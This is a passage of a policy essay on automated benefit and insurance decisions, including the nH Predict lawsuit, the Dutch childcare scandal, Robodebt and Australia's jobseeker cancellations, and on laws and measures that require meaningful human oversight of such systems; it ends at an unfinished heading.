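In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that predicts how long a patient will need in a nursing facility by comparing them with six million earlier patients. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care. It also alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed, but only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving almost all errors uncorrected.

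Neither figure is solid. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) gives the 90 percent "upon information and belief", meaning the lawyers believe it but haven't yet proved it. The 0.2 percent comes from 2021 data on the marketplace plans people buy for themselves, not on Medicare Advantage.

Official figures cover a related decision, whether to approve a patient's admission to a nursing facility. In June 2024 patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 95 percent of those, according to the HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The reversal rate was 97 percent for refusals by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses nH Predict, and 99.7 percent for UnitedHealth's own refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute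 care denials*. The alleged success rate is therefore plausible, but the alleged appeal rate looks far too low. When nearly every appeal succeeds, whether a refused patient gets care depends mostly on whether someone appeals.

These figures don't measure nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its staff stopped using the program in admission reviews in May 2023. If so, naviHealth's denials were still being overturned on appeal a year later without it, and hurried reviews or missing paperwork may be the cause.

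UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. It says that naviHealth's nurses and therapists may approve care but not refuse it, and that they pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. Staff use the program to plan for a patient's return home, for example by arranging home care in time. They also use it to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs to stay, although they make the final choice. So even on the company's account, the program can influence when a patient first faces a possible refusal.

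The patients' lawyers allege that employees had to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length or face discipline. If that is true, staff could approve more care but risked discipline for doing so. The lawyers also allege that UnitedHealth requested new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so it could restart the process. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations.

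One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. His family appealed and lost. The denial would therefore count as correct in any statistic based on reversals, although his lawyers say his therapist's notes showed that he wasn't ready to go home.

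In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims remain, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The court will not decide whether each patient needed more care, so even a victory for the patients would not show how often the refusals were wrong.

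In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about whether it designed the program to override doctors (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*), but refused to make the company release the source code (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By September, the court had not yet decided whether the patients could sue on behalf of everyone affected. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but the court has since asked both sides to propose new dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

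Five patients were suing in their own names in April 2024. By September 2026, three had died and their estates had taken over their claims.

### How the Dutch childcare scandal began

In the Netherlands, parents could go to court and still lose for years, because the courts accepted the rule that was harming them.

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and settles the exact amount after the year ends. In 2013 the public learned that a Bulgarian gang had been exploiting Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded tougher enforcement. The authority set up a team to pursue childminding agencies it suspected of fraud, and expected the recovered money to cover the cost of the extra enforcement. The team often stopped the allowance of every parent who used a suspected agency, without evidence against the individual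 parent.

From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a parent's score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these reviewers received no explanation of why an application had been flagged. This made a fair review harder, because they could not tell whether a high score came from an implausible number of childcare hours or simply from a low income.

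The two methods overlapped, and not every case came from the model. Some of the worst-treated families came to the authority's attention through their agency.

A flag was so dangerous because the authority demanded full repayment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and she can prove that she paid only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. The authority could have reduced her allowance slightly, but instead it would decide that she had no right to any of it and demand the whole €10,000 back. A missing signature could have the same effect. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to many parents it labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

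### The warnings and the courts

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had treated the clients of one agency in Eindhoven wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and Parliament learned of it only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published a report on 232 families from the same case. He called their treatment disproportionately harsh and urged the authority to compensate them. But an ombudsman can only make recommendations, and compensation did not begin for more than two years.

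The courts could have ordered a change, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, had long held that the law did not permit a partial allowance. A parent could therefore prove that she had made a tiny mistake in good faith and still owe the full amount. Because of this, the Dutch parents' losses in court were not much evidence of whether the authority had treated them fairly. In the United States, by contrast, almost everyone who appeals a nursing facility refusal wins, which suggests that the first reviews are poor.

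On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the authority could take proportionality into account, although the text of the law had not changed. In a 2021 review of its own work, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

By then the parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws had spent years extracting documents. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the tax authority, the ministers, the courts and Parliament, which had passed the harsh law. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, reported in 2024.

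*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester's explanation of why outside checks fail in cases like this. People can't see how the system works, the rules and appeal procedures are complicated, and legal aid is scarce. Politicians also have little interest in examining an algorithm closely when they want tougher conditions on benefits. More legal aid would have helped Dutch parents through the procedure, but before October 2019 it would not have changed the rule applied at the end of it.

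### Paying the Dutch families back

By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had asked the government for compensation, and it had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The 232 families in the Ombudsman's report were fewer than one in a hundred of those recognised, so the complaints that led him to a real problem had given him little idea of its size.

Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the government cancels many of their debts. Those with larger losses can claim more, but someone must first reconstruct each family's case, often from incomplete, ten-year-old files. Ministers set aside €500 million for compensation in March 2020. Estimates of the full cost have since risen well above €5 billion, and the government expected the work to continue into 2027. The cost includes both payments to families and the work of examining their cases individually, which the tax authority had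 failed to do before it sent the demands.

### Why Australia's outside bodies did not stop Robodebt

Australia's appeals tribunal recognised that Robodebt was unlawful. Carney, who served part-time on the tribunal for nearly forty years, ruled in March 2017 that the department could not prove a debt by averaging a person's annual income. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

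The rulings changed very little outside those cases. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and each settled only one person's debt. An appeal by the department would have taken the case to a second level, which did publish its decisions, and perhaps on to the Federal Court, which could have set a precedent. The department instead accepted the losses and kept averaging other people's incomes, which Carney calls "gaming" the tribunal. By his count, the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, so five rulings could make little difference unless the department applied them to everyone else.

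The department could similarly avoid a ruling in court by dropping the debt. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the judge little to decide. The department also dropped Deanna Amato's debt, but her lawyers kept the case going. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that the department had no proper evidence for the debt.

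The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme, and did so early. His April 2017 report recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. He depended on the departments for information, and the anti-corruption commission later found that one official had misled the Ombudsman's office. Ministers cited his report to defend the scheme, so the investigation may have helped to prolong it. The Royal Commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times, also lists the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal services among the bodies that failed to hinder Robodebt.

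In August 2025 the Ombudsman's office found that the jobseeker penalty system was operating unlawfully, according to Carney. Parliament had told officials to consider a person's circumstances before imposing certain penalties, but nobody had reprogrammed the software to allow for this. About 50 people a quarter permanently lost their payments, too few for their appeals to draw much attention, while the system suspended payments 194,670 times in the same period.

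### How long the outside checks took

| Case | Practice began | What outside checks had achieved by then | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Court declaration and end of debts based only on averaging, November 2019 | Over 4 years |
| Dutch childcare allowance | 2014, for the families in the Ombudsman's report | Council of State's new reading, October 2019 | About 5 years |
| nH Predict | July 2019, at UnitedHealth | No ruling yet on whether it replaced doctors' decisions | Over 7 years so far |

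The last row shows how long patients may wait to find out whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong, and is not evidence that it did. In the other two cases, someone identified the central problem in 2017, but the practice continued for at least two more years.

When the outside checks finally worked, they helped people whom individual appeals had missed. Australia refunded recipients who had never complained, and the Netherlands compensated parents who had lost in court or never gone there. The inquiries also forced the release of memos and legal advice that no single claimant could have obtained. But these outside checks depended on persistent lawyers, journalists and politicians, and on harm large enough to hold public attention. An error that costs each person $20 a fortnight may never attract that attention, as Centrelink's 16-year mistake with earnings suggests.

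## Laws that require human oversight

Outside checks took years to stop Robodebt's averaging and the harsh Dutch repayment rule. A law that requires a person to be involved before a decision takes effect could prevent such harm much earlier. How much it helps depends on what it requires. Some laws require only that a person be present, while others also require some of the staff, time, skill, information and authority needed to oversee a system.

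### The European Union's two laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a benefit. The exceptions are a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, the person's explicit consent, and a specific law that authorises the decision. Under the first two, the organisation must still let the person obtain "human intervention" and contest the decision. Benefit agencies usually rely on the third exception. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not specify them.

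The word "solely" creates a loophole because an agency could pay someone to approve every automated decision without reviewing it, then argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated. European privacy regulators rejected this argument in guidelines that call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines are not binding law and set no minimum time for a review.

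In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. Without this ruling, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bureau would claim to have decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

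The ruling could matter for welfare too. If one office calculates a risk score and another office's staff almost always follow it, a court might treat the score as the decision, even though an employee signs the letter. Records of how often staff depart from the score would then be useful evidence. An agency might respond by giving staff more freedom to disagree with the score, or by having them disagree just often enough to look independent.

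The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing what an overseer needs. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

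The "support" that Article 26 requires could reasonably include enough time for each case. But the article also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources, so an agency with one reviewer for thousands of cases could argue that it may decide its own staffing. No court has had to settle this, because the rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) moved the start for this group of systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

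The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Dividing a year's wages by 26 is such a rule, so a European version of Robodebt would probably not count as AI under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers any automated processing of personal data.

### Doctors, therapists and eligibility workers in the United States

Under a California law known as SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, health insurers' software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

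This requirement is more demanding than a rule that a doctor must sign, because it describes the work the doctor has to do. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file. Someone who did that could not plausibly claim to have considered each patient's medical history. But the law sets no minimum time per case and does not require insurers to employ enough doctors. A regulator would need records of which files the doctors opened, and for how long, to know whether they had done the work. The law also cannot apply to Medicare Advantage, where the dispute over nH Predict arose, or to the many employers that insure their own workers, because federal law governs both.

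In 2025 three states passed laws on AI in therapy, and they took very different approaches.

- Illinois goes furthest. AI may not talk with clients as a therapist would or make therapeutic decisions independently, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Professionals may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for some further help such as preparing notes. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.
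- Nevada bars companies from offering AI that provides mental health care or claims to. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks but must check what it produces. Public schools may not use it to do the work of a counsellor or psychologist.
- Utah allows therapy chatbots without a human in the conversation. They must disclose that they are not human, and companies face limits on advertising and on selling users' health data. A company gains some legal protection if it files a policy covering matters such as the role of licensed therapists in development, continued testing, and the chatbot's response to users in danger.

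The Illinois law would keep a therapist in every session, but it does nothing to increase the number of therapists. A person on a waiting list loses the option of a chatbot like Therabot and still has no appointment. Utah allows such chatbots and puts most of the human effort into building and testing them. Such testing might have caught the change that let Tessa improvise, if the company had repeated it after the upgrade. Neither approach requires having people read the conversations and contact users in trouble, as the Therabot researchers did.

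An older rule for food aid requires that the people who certify households for SNAP be public employees hired under a merit system, meaning through open competition rather than political favour. The rule protects their independence. Indiana complied with it throughout the IBM contract, but wrongful denials still rose sharply. The rule did not specify what these employees had to know about each applicant or how many applications each of them had to process.

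### New York's two protections

New York tried to protect both human review of automated decisions and the jobs of the people who would do it. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), or LOADinG Act, barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and be able to approve, deny or modify its decisions. A separate clause barred agencies from using such systems to displace employees or take over their current or future duties.

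The combination of the review clause and the jobs clause was unusually good. The review clause covered reviewers' skill and authority but not their time, and the jobs clause would have made it harder to remove the reviewers. However, the definition of public benefits left out federal programmes that the state administers, which seems to exclude SNAP, although another clause covered any system with a material impact on someone's welfare.

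The human review requirement in New York's LOADinG Act never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024 and an amendment removing the requirement on 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. In December 2025, a new law brought back a form of human review and extended it to all government agencies in the state, but another amendment repealed it in February 2026, before any agency had to comply, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated both amendments in private. The sponsor's memo for the first amendment mentioned concerns that some provisions were unnecessarily burdensome, but the public record doesn't show why the review clause in particular was removed.

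The job protections remain and now cover counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public universities as well as state agencies. They expire on 1 July 2028.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the law prevents AI from doing almost any task that civil servants currently do, even if nobody would lose a job or any pay. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average. The objection has some force, because staff who must do every routine task themselves have less time for applicants who need to talk to someone, and an agency may tolerate a backlog that it could have used AI to clear.

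The law is also narrower than either side's description suggests, because the amendment text published by the New York State Senate excludes "basic automation" and simple rule-based systems from its definition of AI. New York could therefore sensibly automate a payment like New Zealand's heating subsidy, but the job protections might not stop the state from replacing investigators with a fixed formula, as Australia did with Robodebt.

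The act's remaining provisions keep people in their jobs but don't require them to check a machine. Some checking would continue anyway, because a caseworker who keeps her duties still interviews applicants. But an agency could probably show her AI recommendations and let her caseload grow as colleagues retire, as long as the AI didn't cause the vacancies. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under the law so far, so nobody knows how strictly a tribunal would interpret it.

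| Law | Requires skill or training | Requires power to change the result | Addresses time or staff numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in guidelines | Only in guidelines | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, through "necessary support" |
| California, insurance denials | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois, therapy | Yes, a professional licence | Yes | No |
| SNAP staffing rule | Merit-based hiring | Yes | No |
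| New York, as signed in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, by protecting jobs |
| New York, now | No | No | Indirectly, by protecting jobs |

Legislators may have good reason to leave out staffing numbers, since a proper review can take anywhere from a minute to several hours, and a fixed minimum would waste money on simple cases. But this lets an agency cut its reviewers from ten to two, as in the invented example earlier, without breaking most of these laws.

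### How 964 Australians lost payments after the law changed

Australia's penalties for unemployed people show that a duty can fail even where the law is clear and a person is already involved. Jobseekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. If they repeatedly fail to do so, the government can cancel their payment, which means they lose four weeks of income and have to apply again.

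Under the process introduced in 2018, an official at Services Australia, which pays benefits, considered whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. If there was no such excuse, the official recorded the failure and the software automatically cancelled the payment. At first this matched the law, under which the government "must" penalise someone who kept failing without an excuse.

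In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may". From then on, an official who rejected a person's excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was right in the circumstances. For example, the person might have missed a morning appointment without a good reason but turned up that afternoon.

Neither the software nor the procedures changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the system cancelled payments as soon as officials recorded a failure, and that the officials never considered the new question. This made the cancellations unlawful. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 such cancellations by July 2024, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but 16 percent of the people using the employment service.

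The mistake began in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, where the policy team believed that the new wording only described existing practice and that the lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers thought the policy team understood what the wording meant, and had never designed that wording to support automated decisions. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department repeated that it did not intend to change any processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

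Quality checks missed the error because both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The department's tests confirmed that the software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman could find no assurance that anyone had tested it against the legislation.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related power that the department had not yet paused.

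Obeying the law would have taken little staff time. There were 985 cancellations over more than two years, or about 36 a month. Spending half an hour considering each one would have taken fewer than 500 hours in total, roughly a third of one employee's working year. A shortage of money or staff therefore can't explain why nobody exercised the discretion. Officials could legally decide not to cancel, but no one had told them so, and the software had no place to record that decision.

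Whether the repair works will depend more on staffing. Private companies and charities under government contract manage most jobseekers and report those who fail to meet requirements. The Ombudsman's second investigation found that these providers gave Services Australia too little information for its own checks. An official who now has to weigh a jobseeker's circumstances may find hardly anything about them in the file, and would then need time to phone the jobseeker.

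The Australian government has promised A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, replied that more staff at Services Australia would make no difference to people whose payments are suspended by providers. The system issues about 2.7 million suspension notices a year, so he is right that the new decision-makers will handle only a small part of its work, but that part includes the harshest penalties.

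By December 2025, 604 people had received about $873,000 in back payments, an average of roughly $1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged the scheme unfair because people seeking more had to find old records to prove losses the government had caused.

The power used against the 964 is still on hold. Simon Duggan, who heads the employment department, expected it to resume in early 2027, once people are involved in key parts of the process (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). He planned to restart some other suspensions and cancellations on 26 October 2026. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that the department confirmed that plan the week before, despite objections from advocates who said it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

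A second safeguard in the 2022 law also failed. It required the head of the department to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as fair process, bias and accessibility, but set no deadline. More than four years later, the framework is still a draft. The department consulted on it in September 2026 and aims to start it in 2027, according to DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*.

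### Australia's planned law on automated decisions

The Robodebt inquiry recommended in July 2023 that Australia legislate for automated decisions across the whole government. The employment department used the work on that legislation as a reason to delay its own framework, so jobseekers went without the protection that Parliament had already ordered.

The Australian government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of leading a framework for federal agencies. It has not yet introduced a bill. New Zealand's 2026 Act grants a wide power to automate but at least ties that power to a published standard that covers human oversight.

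Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services, including aged care and disability support, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is unlikely to support it. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing so that the official framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The Senate's separate bill to restore the aged care override covers only that programme.

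For now, some scrutiny takes place while officials draft new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns them that Senate committees will ask whether a proposed automated system would make discretionary decisions, or apply fixed criteria where each case needs to be judged on its merits. These are the right questions, but they might not have prevented the jobseeker cancellations. The 2022 amendment added a discretion to a process the department had already automated under a general power. Because the amendment proposed no automation itself, a committee looking for new automation could easily have missed it.

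### Ben Green's objection, and the replies

All these laws assume that a person can oversee the system if the law requires it. The technology policy scholar Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made by software alone, requiring that staff be free to override the software, and requiring that oversight be "meaningful".

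Green points to research suggesting that people oversee software badly. They defer to wrong results, and when they do overrule the software, they often pick the wrong cases. Green also argues that requiring oversight reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt systems that would otherwise have met more resistance. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the frontline employee instead of those who chose the system. If both points are right, an oversight rule can be worse than none, because it reduces scrutiny and leaves the software's flaws in place.

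Cigna, UnitedHealth and the US Department of Veterans Affairs have all answered critics by pointing to the people who make the final decisions. Each answer may be true, but patients and veterans learn little from it about how carefully anyone reviewed their cases.

The first step is more open to challenge. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, which shows that people can sometimes do what the rules assume. But a law that requires only that a person make the decision does not guarantee that person the information, practice and authority those screeners had.

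Much of the later research, including *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) and the framework by Gaube and colleagues (2026), accepts that oversight often fails and examines what would make it succeed. On this view, legislators should improve the rules rather than abandon them. Green could fairly reply that governments have had years to do so and that most still leave out time and staffing.

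Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) give him some support in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They point out that the Act's explicit duty on automation bias falls on the companies that make AI, which must help overseers stay aware of the bias. But the bias also comes from the setting in which people work, and awareness alone may not overcome it.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in these systems serve many purposes besides accuracy, such as treating those affected with dignity and taking responsibility for the outcome. Someone about to lose their income may reasonably want a person to hear their side, even one who catches few errors. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but calling their involvement a safety check is dishonest if they can't change anything.

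Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice and produce evidence that its staff can oversee the system in the way it claims, and that the public should be able to review both. This would take time and money, and delay useful systems along with harmful ones. A favorable finding could also become outdated as experienced staff leave. But the requirement would probably have exposed the jobseeker problem quickly. If the employment department had needed to show how often officials rejected an excuse but chose not to cancel the payment, it would have discovered that its software didn't let them make that choice.

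## Ways to automate and keep the checks

To meet Green's test, an agency would have to show that its staff can catch errors, not just that it employs some. Eight measures could help, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Automate approvals and leave adverse decisions to people | Good evidence from US Medicaid that automatic approval helps |
| Fund review separately and delay staff savings | A proposal, though a US food aid rule does part of it |
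| Limit each reviewer's caseload | Long used in US laboratories; a proposal for welfare |
| Allow overrides, record the reasons and publish the rates | Some evidence for overrides, little for publishing rates |
| Audit random cases and plant known errors | Random audits are well established; planting errors in casework is a proposal |
| Keep some casework unassisted | A proposal |
| Set error levels at which the system stops | A proposal, though US states have paused faulty systems after harm |
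| Give a therapy chatbot a responsible clinician, a route to a person and monitoring that matches its trial | One trial with close monitoring; otherwise a proposal |

### Automate approvals, not refusals

States normally check once a year whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. By law they must first try to do this with data they already hold. Wage records are among the most common sources, according to the National Association of Medicaid Directors. If the data show that someone qualifies, software renews the coverage and the person doesn't have to do anything. Otherwise the state sends a form, and a caseworker usually handles the reply.

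In May 2026, 5.7 million people in Medicaid and a related children's programme were due for renewal, according to the *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees both programmes. States renewed 48 percent automatically from existing data and 20 percent from a form. Another 15 percent lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, and 13 percent were still waiting at the end of the month. The share renewed automatically ranged from 7 percent in one state to 82 percent in another.

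Some of that gap came from bad software. Starting in 2023, a six-person team from the US Digital Service, then a federal technology unit, helped eight states check their code against the actual rules. Luke Farrell, who worked on the project, describes it in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*. One error the team corrected was multiplying people's quarterly income by 12 instead of 4, which tripled their apparent annual income.

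*Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) describes a study of four of the eight states, where automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points compared with other states. Procedural denials fell by 8.3 points. Renewals of all kinds rose by only 7.7 points, so most of the extra automatic renewals probably went to people who would have kept their coverage anyway but no longer had to fill in a form or wait for a caseworker. Farrell also co-wrote the study, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

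But when temporary federal waivers that made automatic renewal easier expired in mid-2025, California did not continue most of them. Its automatic renewals fell from 78.0 to 35.7 percent in one quarter, and its overall renewal rate fell from 90.8 to 69.2 percent, according to Georgetown CCF's *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026). The waivers may have renewed some people who no longer qualified, but most of the people who lost coverage lost it because of paperwork.

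Automating only approvals can still do great harm. Suppose a mother's pay rises above the income limit for adults while her son still qualifies under the higher limit for children. The software should renew the boy's coverage and send the mother a form. But in 29 states it assessed the household as a whole, so the boy would also lose coverage if nobody returned the form. About 420,000 eligible people lost coverage this way, according to GAO's *Federal Oversight of State Eligibility Redeterminations Should Reflect Lessons Learned after COVID-19* (2024).

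These people lost coverage because the software didn't approve them and they then missed a deadline, even though it had found none of them ineligible. An agency that leaves adverse decisions to staff therefore has to include those triggered when someone doesn't respond, as New Zealand's suspensions are. Before ending someone's coverage, a caseworker could check the file for evidence that the person still qualifies and try to phone them.

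That takes staff time. Automatic approval also requires states to have engineers who can find mistakes in the code, and Farrell says the federal team that did this work no longer exists in the same form. Some approvals will also be wrong, as some were with VA's automated death claims.

Health insurers that run Medicaid plans often use the same design when a doctor asks permission to treat a patient. MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress, reports in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) that states and plans said their software either approves a request or passes it to a clinician. Six states require by law that a person review every adverse decision by a health plan. But MACPAC found no state that formally monitors this automation specifically, and no study has compared wrongful denials with and without it. If clinicians sign refusals as quickly as Cigna's reportedly did,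 the design offers little protection.

### Delay the staff savings

An agency could keep separate budgets for review and for running the software, and count no savings from cutting reviewers until audits show that errors have not risen. In the invented agency with ten reviewers, waiting six months before cutting eight of them would cost $300,000.

US food aid has a partial safeguard. eCFR's *Major changes in program design* covers states that give software substantially more of their caseworkers' duties, or cut those staff by more than 5 percent in a year. The state must normally tell USDA 120 days ahead, predict the effect on payment errors and wrongful denials, and describe a backup plan. It must then report data on applications and denials until a year after the change is fully in place. Under guidance from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2025), AI tools need either this notice or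 a federal waiver, depending on what they do.

The rule makes officials write down a prediction that others can check, but the state doesn't need approval and can take the savings at once. The thresholds also miss slow decline. The limit over two years is 8 percent, so a state could cut its staff by 4 percent every year without reporting it and lose a third of them in ten years.

From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more in SNAP, the federal food aid program, may have to pay part of the cost of benefits, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). This gives them a stronger reason to keep staff who prevent wrong payments. But FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that a state could bring its payment error rate to zero by refusing everyone. Congress used to fund bonuses for good performance, including low rates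 of wrongful denials, but ended them in 2018. Any condition for releasing savings should therefore cover wrongful denials as well as wrong payments.

Annual budgets work against this measure. The Australian National University's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* summarises research by Jacob Priergaard, who found that Australia's welfare agency had to find savings every year. Because the agency delivered services but did not set policy, it could save money only by becoming more efficient or enforcing compliance more strictly. Such an agency will be tempted to spend its review budget on something else, so a finance ministry or public auditor may need to control that budget.

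### Limit each reviewer's caseload

US laboratories have limited reviewers' workloads for decades. In 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported that cut-price laboratories were giving staff an incentive to rush when checking Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer. A law passed the next year led to a limit of 100 slides a day, read over at least eight hours, which allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may read up to 50. Supervisors must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reconsider it every six months (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*).

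Laboratories bought machines that pick out suspicious areas of a slide. Regulators allowed screeners to examine up to 200 slides a day with one of these systems, although most studies found that the machines raised productivity by only 30 to 50 percent. In 2010 regulators clarified that a slide counts as half a slide toward the daily limit if the screener looks only at the areas the machine chose, and as one and a half if the screener then has to read all of it.

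Ann Moriarty, who chaired a national committee on this kind of testing, credited the limits with part of the improvement in quality since 1988. She also told Paxton that studies had found that accuracy fell as volume rose. But laboratories adopted other controls at the same time, and she acknowledged that the original number had no scientific basis. California has a lower limit of 80, and the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed the same limit in new standards.

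Moriarty worried that managers would treat the limit as a quota. Enforcement was weak too. Robert Bredt, an experienced inspector, said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff exceeding the limit, because someone had to check with a calculator. Software that records every case could check automatically.

A benefit agency could adopt the weighted count, for example by scoring a simple refusal as one and a refusal that needs a telephone call as three. It could then lower a reviewer's limit if audits show missed errors. At 45 minutes a case, one reviewer can check about 2,000 refusals a year, so an agency with 20,000 refusals would need ten reviewers, and the limit would make that need hard to hide. When more cases arrive than reviewers can check, some clients will have to wait. The agency should keep paying existing clients until a reviewer reaches their case, because otherwise the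 limit will only replace hurried refusals with long delays.

### Record every override

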